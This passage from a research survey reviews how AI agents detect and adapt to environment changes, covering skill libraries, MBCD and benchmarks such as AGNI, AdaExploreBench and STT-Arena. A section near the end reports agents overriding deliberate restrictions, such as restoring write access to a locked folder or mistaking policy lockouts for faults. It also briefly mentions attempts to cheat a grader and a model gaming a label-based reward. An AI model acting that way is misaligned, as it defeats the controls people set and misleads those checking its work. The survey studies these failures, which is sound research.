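Whether the old steps are worth keeping depends on who or what relies on them. Suppose the robot planned to press the button, drive through the door and hand over the parcel, but the button doesn't work. The detour takes 6 steps and keeps only the handover. Waiting for a colleague to open the door takes 8 steps but also keeps the drive through the door. If nothing else depends on the route, the detour is better. If someone is waiting behind the door with a second parcel, and collecting it later would take 3 extra steps, the detour takes 9 steps in total and the robot should wait.

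## Reusing, repairing and adding skills

Revising a plan helps only if some combination of the agent's existing skills still reaches the goal. Suppose a maintenance crew fits a corridor door with a stronger spring, and the door now closes before the robot can drive through. The robot can still make today's delivery by taking a detour. But if the crew has fitted the same spring throughout the building, every plan that includes going through a door fails there, and the planner soon runs out of routes. The robot then needs to change its set of skills.

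### Four responses to a change

A skill has starting conditions, a behaviour and an expected result. After a change, the agent can keep the skill, adjust its starting conditions, retrain its behaviour or learn a new skill:

| What the robot finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The door closes faster, but the robot still gets through | Keep the skill |
| The robot gets through only when its parcel is light | Narrow the conditions to light parcels |
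| The door now also opens from the far side | Widen the conditions to both sides |
| The robot is always too slow, but could drive faster | Retrain the behaviour |
| A revolving door has replaced the old one | Learn a new skill |

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) gives each skill a list of known ways it can fail and a validator that checks its result.

Changing the conditions takes only a few trials, but it leaves some situations uncovered. If the robot has to take the detour with heavy parcels, each one adds 4 steps, so retraining that takes 2,000 steps of practice would save as many steps as it used after 500 heavy parcels. Retraining could also make the robot worse at doors that still have the old spring, in which case the robot should keep the old skill and add a second one.

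### MBCD: a model and a policy for each context

The MBCD algorithm of Alegre and colleagues decides whether to keep the current behaviour, reuse an earlier one or create a new one. It assumes that the environment switches between contexts, each with its own fixed transition and reward rules. For each context encountered, MBCD stores a record of experience, a policy and a dynamics model. The model consists of five neural networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. The policy learns from real experience and from single steps that the model simulates.

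At every step, MBCD updates a CUSUM statistic for each known context. The statistic grows when that context's stored model predicts events better than the current model does. An unknown context has no stored model, so MBCD uses an imaginary one whose prediction always misses the observation by δ standard deviations.

A single measurement shows how the statistics compete. Suppose that all the models have the same variance, that the current model misses the measurement by e standard deviations, and that model k misses it by e_k. The increments are then

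- for context k: (e² − e_k²)/2;
- for "new": (e² − δ²)/2.

With δ = 2, the score for "new" rises by 2.5 when the current model's prediction is off by 3. If a stored model predicts the same measurement exactly, the score for that model's context rises by 4.5, more than the score for "new". More generally, a known context scores higher than "new" if its model is typically off by less than δ. When the current model is off by only 1, the score for "new" falls by 1.5 and stays near zero.

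MBCD then applies this rule:

1. If no statistic exceeds the threshold h, stay in the current context.
2. Otherwise, switch to the context with the highest statistic.
3. If that context is a known one, reuse its model and policy.
4. If it is "new", create a fresh model and an empty record, and start the new policy as a copy of the current one.

After a switch, MBCD resets the statistics and discards the simulated experience, which came from the wrong model.

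For a simulated running robot, Alegre and colleagues set the threshold h to 100, which in theory gives a false alarm rate of about 10⁻⁴³. This high threshold adds little delay because each step supplies 18 measurements. If the current model's predictions are off by 3 standard deviations on all 18, the score for "new" rises by 45 per step and crosses the threshold on the third step. That false alarm rate would hold only if the models were exactly right, which learned models never are.

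A newly created model predicts badly at first, so every step would look like another new context. MBCD therefore has a warm-up period and computes the statistics only once its five networks largely agree. This assumes that each new context lasts long enough to learn. Alegre and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because any method fails if contexts can change arbitrarily fast.

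### MBCD in a running robot and a maze

The running robot, Half-Cheetah, has six joints and must move forward at a target speed. Alegre and colleagues added a headwind, disabled or reversed a joint, or changed the target speed. They compared MBCD with MBPO, a similar learner with only one model and one policy, and with SAC, which has no model.

MBCD had no advantage over MBPO when a context was new, and the performance of both dropped for a while. MBCD did better after about 160,000 steps, when earlier contexts began to return. It recognised them within a few steps, reused the stored policies and performed almost optimally. MBPO and SAC had partly overwritten what they had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

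In a harder test, where the context changed every 25 steps, MBCD earned nearly as much reward as an oracle with the optimal policy for every context and immediate notice of each change. The test followed an initial training period, so it shows that MBCD can select an existing skill quickly, but not that it can learn a new one in 25 steps.

MBCD never created a separate context for the wind because the wind barely altered the robot's movements. It used its default model and policy instead and lost little reward. The setting δ determines how different a context must be to get its own skill. But MBCD measures this difference by prediction error, so it could merge two contexts that have slightly different dynamics but need different behaviour. It could also create an unnecessary policy for a large change that doesn't affect the best action.

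In the other test environment, a particle searches a maze for a hidden goal while the walls or the goal move. MBCD's reward stayed high and roughly constant, whereas MBPO and SAC sometimes failed. Alegre and colleagues also tested two meta-learning methods, which train on many contexts in advance to produce one model that adapts from very little data. From step 3,000, the maze contexts were unlike those in training. MBCD's reward dipped briefly, but the meta-learning methods performed poorly. On Half-Cheetah, with a different joint disabled every 100 steps, MBCD earned more reward than the meta-learning methods, though its results varied more.

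### One adaptable policy or many specialised ones

Separate policies prevent forgetting, but MBCD needs one for every combination of changes. Ten buttons that can each work or fail produce 1,024 contexts. A causal model could cover all of them with two versions of each button's mechanism, 20 in total. MBCD also learns each new dynamics model from scratch, even if only one button differs. Alegre and colleagues leave the transfer of knowledge between contexts to future work.

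CSR instead uses a single policy that receives a description of the current change as an input. This works well for conditions that vary by degree, such as the stiffness of a spring, because the policy can interpolate between values it has encountered, but it works less well for sharply different conditions. Alegre and colleagues attribute the poor results of the meta-learning methods to models that average over structurally different contexts. For a robot that encounters hinged doors with a range of springs and a few revolving doors, a sensible compromise would be one adjustable skill for the hinged doors and a separate skill for the revolving ones.

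### Learning a missing skill during a plan

MBCD changes the agent's whole policy, even when only one step of a task has stopped working. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, limit the learning to that step by combining a symbolic planner with reinforcement learning. The planner works with operators, which have preconditions and effects, and a learned policy carries out each operator. If an operator fails or the plan needs one that doesn't exist, the agent interrupts the plan and practises from that point:

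1. It narrows the failed operator. If "reach the table" fails because of a closed door, the agent stops assuming that it can reach the table, but still assumes that it can reach the chair.
2. It explores, with a reward for finding transitions that its neural model of the environment predicts badly.
3. It turns the symbolic changes it observes into candidate operators and generalises them. After picking up an apple, for example, it assumes that it can pick up an orange.
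4. It plans with these candidates and gets a reward for each step of the plan that it achieves. If its total reward does not improve, it raises the cost of the operators in that plan, so that the planner tries others.
5. Once the new policy succeeds often enough, the agent stores it as an operator and resumes the original plan.

Lorang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that puts a can in a bin. They introduced five novelties one after another, such as a locked door in front of the bin. Each agent trained until it succeeded 80 per cent of the time or had taken 500,000 steps. Neither reinforcement learning alone nor replanning alone ever succeeded within that limit. The new method matched or beat the final success rate of the other hybrid systems on all five novelties and adapted fastest on four. HyGOAL, an earlier hybrid, adapted faster to the locked door, because the new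 method has to encounter a rare transition by chance before it can plan with it.

Even the new method needed tens of thousands of steps to adapt. Lorang and colleagues reset every agent to its original skills between novelties, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning a new skill damages old ones. They report that planning slows as operators accumulate and that planning less often only partly solves this.

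An agent can handle some changes without practice. Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), in *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, built an agent for the pogo-stick task in a version of Minecraft. It uses known actions and rules about objects, and has no learned skills. After each action, it compares the facts it predicted with the facts it observes. Its rules treat any material not listed as unbreakable as breakable, so when an unfamiliar fence appeared around the crafting table, the agent inferred that it could break the fence and added that step to its plan. It finished in 90.4 steps on average, compared with 87.7 without the fence.

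An outside team that knew nothing about the agent's design then tested it on 180 scenarios. The agent raised no false alarms and detected 84.5 per cent of the novelties. It detected 90 to 100 per cent of new kinds of object, but only 64 to 68 per cent of changes to familiar ones. It missed a change in the material of the boundary walls, for example, because it had no expectations about what they were made of. It is less certain how often the agent completed its task, because the paper gives averages of 76 to 91 per cent for the six categories of scenario but 56 per cent overall, and an overall average can't be lower than every category's average.

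Inference cannot always replace practice. When a new kind of tree yielded more wood, the agent ignored it and used the trees it knew. If only the new trees had been available, the agent would not have known how to use them. An agent could therefore try inference first and practice only when inference fails.

### Skills stored as text

Agents built on language models usually store skills outside the model, as written instructions or short programs that the model can load for a task. Editing these takes far less effort than retraining a policy. Research on such skill libraries has grown quickly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) covers 124 papers, 103 of which appeared in the first five months of 2026.

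These skills go out of date when the software they rely on changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checked 49 real skills and found that 22 had at least one outdated assumption. The paper's tool, SkillGuard, extracts a skill's assumptions and monitors only the ones its operation depends on. For example, it monitors a version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill was still valid, whereas checking every web address and version number had a false positive rate of 40 per cent.

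However, SkillGuard misses many real changes. It flagged 14 of the 49 skills but missed 10 outdated ones. Twelve of the flagged skills were originally labelled outdated, and Fan and colleagues later concluded that the other two were too.

A language model repaired outdated skills in 78 per cent of cases when SkillGuard identified the assumption that had failed, compared with 10 per cent when the model was told only that the skill was outdated. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 60 per cent, which is not significantly different from 78 per cent in a sample of this size. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, whether or not the repaired skill worked. SkillGuard repaired none of the three skills whose login method had changed.

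Sometimes the agent should keep its skill library unchanged and choose its actions more carefully. In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) let agents learn skills on three web systems, then changed the sites but not the tasks. Averaged across the original sites and versions with a newer release or a different theme, success was 41 per cent with no further changes, 35 per cent after further changes to page layout and code, and 19 per cent when pop-ups blocked the page. With the same library, having the agent check which actions were possible on the current page raised average success from 37.9 to 41.3 per cent.

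Broken skills probably explain only part of these losses. The success rate of one agent, SkillWeaver, fell from 35 per cent on the original sites to 10 per cent on newer versions with pop-ups, although only about 5 per cent of its skill calls failed there. Another agent called a skill only about once in every six tasks.

### Edits that damage the library

A form of forgetting can also occur in text libraries. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how a series of edits, each reasonable on its own, can shift a general rule towards the latest case, fill a skill with incidental details, or overwrite useful content.

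To measure such damage, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, pair each change with tasks it affects and tasks that should still work as before. They also carry each updated skill into the next round, so that errors can accumulate. In four sequences of 16 updates, a language model that rewrote the entire stored text each time produced the correct result after 56 of the 64 updates. All eight failures came from one mistake, which persisted from the eighth update to the fifteenth and also contaminated a backup.

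A system that made targeted edits, checked them and restored earlier versions directly was correct at all 64 points. It used 42,225 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) instead of 958,833. Several parts of the system could explain the improvement, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two kinds of targeted edit. Making the model state what kind of requirement it was changing raised the number of correct first attempts from 44 to 63 with one model and from 49 to 55 with another. Some of this gain came from fewer formatting errors, and a shared repair step brought every version to 64. These checks compare the stored text with the expected text and don't test complete tasks.

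### Near-duplicates and crowded libraries

Adding a new skill after every change eventually makes it hard to find the right one. In *Skill-Use* (2026), language models usually loaded the correct skill when it was the only one available. They did so less often with ten skills, but adding another ten or twenty made little difference. In most errors, the model used no skill at all. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that selection accuracy fell sharply beyond 50 to 100 skills for the GPT models it tested, although the skills were artificial. It recommends merging skills that are too similar.

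Better search can postpone the problem. In *SkillZip* (2026), one search method chose a similar but wrong skill 8.5 per cent of the time in a library of 200 skills and 48.2 per cent of the time in a library of 100,000. For a method that compared the sections relevant to carrying out the task, instead of whole skills, the error rate rose from 4.2 to 12.4 per cent.

SkillOps maintains the skill library by merging duplicates, repairing or removing failing skills, and adding missing validators. It uses fixed rules that need almost no calls to a language model. Adding it to agents that search a library raised their success on simulated household tasks by 0.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The complete SkillOps agent beat its best competitor by 8.8 points, but it also has its own planner, so the smaller figures are a better estimate of what maintenance contributes. Song and colleagues counted a task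 as successful if the agent's sequence of actions exactly matched a reference, which tests the plan but not its execution.

### Testing and retiring skills

Frequent use of a library is not evidence that it helps. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFlow*, had 11 models work through 166 office-type tasks in 20 families. Each model started every family with no skills, and could write, revise or delete skills after each task. Some of the results were:

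| Model | Success without skills | Success with its own skills | Skills written per family | Tasks in which it used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 2.5 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | 1.5 | 67% |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | 5.45 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 1.1 | 85% |

GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills more often than any other model and also lost the most tasks. It lost ten, though some of that loss may be due to chance. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also found that this model keeps a small library and reuses it often, whereas the older GPT-4o accumulates many narrow skills that it seldom uses. A small library may be easier to manage, but if a frequently used skill contains a mistake, the model repeats that mistake in many tasks.

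A direct way to test a skill is to run the same tasks with and without it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) cites such a comparison of 49 public software-engineering skills, in which 39 did not raise the pass rate. A skill may add nothing because it is poor or because the model can already do the task. Because a skill that does not help one model may help another, a shared library should not delete a skill on the evidence of one model.

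To catch skills that get worse, *EvoMoSkill* (2026) regularly reruns a fixed set of tasks and compares each skill's success rate with its rate when it entered the library. It retires skills that show a lasting decline. A rule that removed every new skill that failed on its first two uses would discard 4 per cent of the skills that work 80 per cent of the time. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore protects new skills until enough evidence has accumulated.

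The methods differ most in how they treat retired skills. EvoMoSkill keeps them as drafts for later revision and testing. *Selm* (2026) moves them to a "graveyard" and blocks them from returning under the same identity. The *Trackable* method lets skills return if they were retired because the model no longer needed them, but it permanently excludes harmful skills and rejects new ones that resemble them. Permanent exclusion keeps bad advice out, but it is risky in an environment that can change back. For example, a skill that failed with new door springs would work again if the maintenance crew refitted the old ones.

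## How well language-model agents notice change and revise

Agents built on language models usually have no explicit causal model and no separate change detector. Their assumptions about their environment, such as a computer or a building, are implicit in what the model learned in training and what it has read so far in the task. When an assumption fails, the same model has to detect the failure and respond to it. It can fail to look for evidence, to notice the evidence it has, to work out the cause, or to give up its old approach. Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 show how often agents fail and, to some extent, at which of these steps.

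### Breaking one assumption at a time

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, study agents that do computer tasks by typing commands and reading the output. Their method, AGNI, takes a task that an agent can already do and breaks one assumption behind the agent's success. In one task, for example, agents start a server with nohup, a standard program that keeps a process running in the background. AGNI adds a script with the same name, and the computer runs this script instead, which does not launch the server. The server still starts if the agent launches it without nohup.

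AGNI builds each changed task in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instructions don't guarantee, such as a tool, a file format or write access to a folder.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions and builds it into the environment. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same.
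4. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.
5. It discards the task if any successful attempt got by without adapting, or if any attempt tried to cheat the grader.

Singh and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task, with and without the change. On the first of three task sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent:

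| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

Success on the original tasks does not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but more than 12 points lower than both after it. On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on one and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on the other.

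These figures don't show how often a change would disrupt a working agent, because AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution intact. The selection also helps GPT-5.5 by removing tasks it never solved, but hurts it by aiming the changes at its usual behaviour. The changes were still relevant to the other models, since every model used the changed part of the environment in more than 90 per cent of its runs.

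### Where the runs go wrong

AGNI's published examples include all four kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Not seeking evidence | GPT-5.5 builds a web service and confirms that the file exists, but never launches it, so it doesn't discover a setting that stops the service from starting. |
| Not noticing | Kimi-2.6 reads a biography that lacks the update the user asked for, but accepts the version-control system's report that the conflict is resolved. |
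| Not diagnosing | GPT-OSS-120B gets four output files instead of three and blames a blank line. It never opens the input file, where a header line appears twice. |
| Not revising | GPT-5.4-mini sees that nohup fails and keeps trying launch commands that use nohup. |

The failures overlap. GPT-5.4-mini had not worked out why the launch failed, which may be why it kept trying. The failures also vary between runs. In another run of the same task, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, dropped `nohup` and succeeded.

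To find out how far each run got, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step that the models took on the changed tasks. Two of the models compare as follows:

| Share of runs in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| found an approach that got past it | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

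GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes equally often, but Grok-4.20 dropped 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, while GPT-5.5 dropped two. Most of GPT-5.5's failures come from the fifth of runs in which it never recognised a problem. GPT-5.5 would therefore benefit most from better detection, and Grok-4.20 would benefit more from better diagnosis.

Differences in reasoning settings may explain some of this contrast. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, which lets a model write out long reasoning before it acts, while Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high effort, its success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and almost matched GPT-5.5, and Kimi-2.6 did worse at high effort than at medium.

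Agents that revise their approach seem to do better when they diagnose the change first. Grok-4.20 completed 64 per cent of tasks when it revised after a diagnosis and 20 per cent when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96 and 68 per cent. This doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the difference, because a change that is easy to diagnose may also be easy to work around. The weaker models also retried failed approaches more often. Grok-4.20 did so at least once in 41 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5.

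In a separate test, the instructions stated exactly what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2 and 82.1 per cent for individual models. Most of the loss therefore comes from not knowing about the change at the start, and less than a third from the changed task being harder. The test can't distinguish agents that failed to look for the change from those that failed to notice or diagnose it, because agents told about the change don't need to do any of these things. They also don't have to abandon a half-finished approach.

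### Looking for evidence

In most AGNI tasks, an agent encounters the change even if it isn't looking for it. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when they have to look for the change. In each of 256 episodes, the agent handles a series of cases in a field such as healthcare or finance. Each case is a set of numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and in which direction. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. One number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third reverses its effect, so that a high value now calls for a weaker action instead of a stronger one.

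Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up test cases, called probes, and see what every action would earn. It decides how many to try. After each batch, it learns what its choices earned, but the cases and choices then disappear from its context. A fall in earnings can therefore show that the rule has changed, but the agent needs new probes to find out how it changed.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones, with partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best. All eight models scored below 70 per cent. The table shows the top five, with a second score for how well they could name what had changed:

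| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Score for naming the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% |

Wang and colleagues then altered the test to see what was limiting the models. Keeping the rule fixed raised calibrated accuracy by 6.2 points on average, ranging from almost nothing for GPT-6 Sol to 14.7 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Letting the agents keep their past cases while the rule still changed raised it by 9.4 points. The models thus reason better from evidence they are given than from evidence they have to collect. However, the size of this effect depends on the test's unusual removal of past cases, since most working agents can reread their own records.

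Past records can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it could keep its old cases. It probed less and probably kept relying on cases from before the change.

Requiring every agent to probe before each batch raised the average number of different probes from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell by 2.0 points. Which probes an agent runs matters more than how many it runs, as with the robot's tests of the corridor door.

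An agent can test for change by repeating an old probe. If the same case now earns a different amount, the rule must have changed. Models that named the change at above-chance rates did better in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier probes. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated 16 probes per episode, compared with 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and was still worse at naming the change. It apparently used the evidence it collected less effectively.

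People seem to run such comparisons without being told to. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and language models explore 43 small grid worlds whose objects move and react according to unstated rules. Players could return a world to its starting state at any time. People reset every world at least once, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions, the similarity between actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Replaying a sequence with one action changed lets a player see what that action does. Warrier and colleagues caution that they found only a correlation between this habit and better scores.

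An agent may also look for evidence early and then mostly stop. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in a grid game whose conditions shift every 25 steps. The stronger models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, although later shifts could make that information out of date. This is weak evidence of a failure to look for change, because the models can learn of the shifts from the game's event log.

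### Noticing that a rule has changed

AutumnBench, a benchmark made up of Warrier and colleagues' grid worlds, includes a direct test of change detection. After exploring a world, the player enters a version in which one rule changes at some point, and must report the first step that breaks the old rules. An exact answer earns full credit, a late one earns partial credit, and an early one, which is a false alarm, earns none.

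The study recruited 517 people online, each of whom solved five problems. Each problem had 20 human attempts, and the human baseline uses the 80th-percentile score on each problem. This baseline was 90.2 per cent across three kinds of task: change detection, planning, and predicting a hidden part of the picture. It represents a capable and attentive person, so it overstates the average participant's performance.

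The original comparison included five models from 2025. The best, o3, scored 27.5 per cent overall, 32.6 per cent on planning and 22.2 per cent on change detection. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, which scored 39.9 per cent overall, 55.8 per cent on planning and 19.8 per cent on change detection. With one attempt at each of 43 problems, the small difference in change detection could easily be chance, but there is no sign that change detection improved along with planning.

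The ability to write software doesn't predict this skill either. Across the six models, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with overall AutumnBench scores but only 0.26 with change-detection scores.

A low score on this task can also reflect poor exploration, since some rule changes take effect only after the player does something specific. A player that acted at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80 per cent of cases on average, but never in two of the worlds. An accurate model of the world is also not enough by itself to match people. Warrier and colleagues tested an agent with access to the true rules of each original world, and it still did worse than people on all three kinds of task.

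AdaExploreBench measures noticing by asking each model to describe the hidden rule before and after the change. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3 per cent of the episodes where they could be compared, and in 65.6 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Six models had learned enough before the change for a drop in accuracy to be meaningful. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points straight after the change, and all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level at the end of the episode.

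The models were better at noticing that a different number now mattered than at noticing that an effect had reversed. In 17.7 per cent of episodes they fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1 per cent. To recognise a reversal, a model has to keep its correct belief that a number matters and revise only the direction of the effect.

### Acting on outdated beliefs

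An agent can also notice a contradiction without revising its rules. Warrier and colleagues read the notes models wrote while playing and found that the models often kept relying on the rules they had learned first, even after acknowledging that new observations contradicted them. This was most common when the models had to predict a hidden part of the picture.

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) study the same habit in office and logistics work with *STT-Arena*, a benchmark of 227 tasks. In each task, an agent uses simulated software tools to book, deliver or reschedule something, and conditions change partway through. For example, an agent sends insulin to a clinic, which then shortens its opening hours while the vehicle is on its way. To deliver on time, the agent has to cancel the delivery, pick a faster vehicle and plan a direct route.

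The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.4 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 34.5 per cent. On the hardest solvable tasks, where one disruption leads to others, every model completed less than 25 per cent. With eight attempts per task, the best model that Hui and colleagues tested this way still solved fewer than half.

By comparing successful and failed runs, they identified three recurring mistakes:

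- The agent acts on an outdated state. In one run, it keeps retrying a route after a blockage has closed it.
- It misreads the cause. It may take a missing record for a temporary glitch, for example, or an impossible request for one that needs another try.
- It doesn't check the result of its own correction. In one run, the agent reallocates supplies successfully but never checks whether they now cover the full demand.

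An agent that has noticed a change, diagnosed it and chosen a reasonable response can still fail if it doesn't compare the outcome with the goal. A tool's report that an action succeeded shows only that the action ran.

### When the obstacle is a prohibition

In AGNI's tasks, the agent is always supposed to get past the obstacle. If a folder has become read-only, Singh and colleagues count restoring write access as a successful adaptation. In a real office, an administrator may have locked the folder on purpose, in which case the right revision is to stop or ask. The error message can be the same in both cases, so the agent has to consider who might have set the restriction and why.

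STT-Arena comes closer to testing this distinction. Some of its agents mistook a lockout required by policy for an error in their own input, and one mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault. Of the 227 tasks, 30 have no solution, and an agent passes these only if it recognises this and tells the user. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52 per cent of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 63 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 7 per cent. However, an impossible task is easier in one respect than a forbidden one, because a forbidden action may work, and the agent then has to refrain from something that would complete the task.

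The delay from asking is usually small compared with the harm from overriding a deliberate restriction. If asking takes 5 steps and overriding a deliberate lock does harm equivalent to 500 steps, asking is better whenever the chance that the lock is deliberate exceeds 1 per cent. An agent that has no authority to override locks should ask however small that chance is.

Training on obstacles could make this problem worse. An agent rewarded only for finishing has no reason to distinguish a fault from a prohibition. AGNI rejects attempts that break the task's explicit requirements, but a restriction may come from someone who didn't write the task. Singh and colleagues suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries.

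### Training agents on changed environments

Singh and colleagues also used AGNI to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. The table shows how often the smaller model then succeeded on tasks it had not trained on:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
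|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Original tasks, plus predicting the computer's output | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| Original tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Each task in both its original and changed versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Both versions, plus stating the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

Ordinary training widened the gap in success between original and changed tasks from 29 to 46 points, because the model learned strategies that worked only while their assumptions held. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on changed tasks and barely reduced it on the original ones.

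Learning to predict the computer's output helped nearly as much, although that model never trained on a changed task. This fits the idea that an agent with better predictions recognises unexpected outcomes sooner, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the model also became much better at the original tasks.

The method in the last row of the table also requires the model to state, with each command, whether it is executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Asking for these labels without further training raised success on changed tasks from 29.5 to 32.6 per cent, and training with them raised it to 37.9 per cent.

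Rewarding the labelled behaviour directly was much less useful. One version gave the model a bonus for trying new fixes after it had labelled a step as diagnosis or revision. The model then soon followed 88.2 per cent of failures with such a label, up from 31.5 per cent. But its commands also failed more often, at 41.2 per cent, up from 17.0 per cent, and success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent. The reward depended on the labels and on which commands ran, so a model could receive it without a correct diagnosis. Two other versions, which also rewarded checking the final result, left success on changed tasks almost unchanged at 38.0 and 38.8 per cent.

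The gains carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks from another source. There, training on both versions of each task raised success on changed tasks from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 2.9 to 5.5 per cent for Qwen3-14B.

Hui and colleagues had a language model edit examples of successful runs so that the agent in them diagnoses a failure before retrying, refreshes its information after a change and checks the final state. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the examples. Its success rate was 10.6 per cent before training, 23.1 per cent after training on the original examples and 25.1 per cent after training on the edited ones. The model trained on the edited examples also needed fewer than half as many tool calls as the one trained on the originals. Further reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 27.2 per cent.

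The trained model scored below Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several others, although the paper's abstract says it outperforms frontier models. Training raised its success at recognising unsolvable tasks from 10 to 64 per cent. These tasks make up 13 per cent of the benchmark but account for about 43 per cent of the overall gain. Success on solvable tasks also rose, by 10 to 11 points at each level of difficulty, so the model had not simply learned to give up.

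### Evidence on newer models

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. AGNI includes no OpenAI model later than GPT-5.5 and no Claude or Gemini model. AdaExploreBench includes GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but no Claude model and no version of GPT-6 Astra. The newest Claude model in both STT-Arena and AutumnBench is Opus 4.6, and AutumnBench includes no OpenAI model later than o3.

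Such scores can go out of date quickly, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Its review of 160 replays found that the models could understand an action's immediate effect and still misunderstand the game as a whole. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent by 24 July 2026. In the same month, an agent that can build and test an executable world model scored 100 per cent on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

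ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment, which is a different skill from noticing that a familiar one has changed. An agent in a new game knows it must learn how the game works, but one whose plan has been working must first notice some reason to doubt that plan. Claude Opus 4.6's results on AutumnBench, where it was much better at planning but no better at detecting change, suggest that agents can improve at learning new environments without improving at noticing changes.

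## Whether causal world models work outside simple settings

An explicit causal model might help language-model agents handle change better, but one that works in a toy problem may fail when nobody supplies its variables or its graph. Researchers have tested such models on everything from random graphs to customer-service tasks, and the tests differ in how much the researchers supplied in advance:

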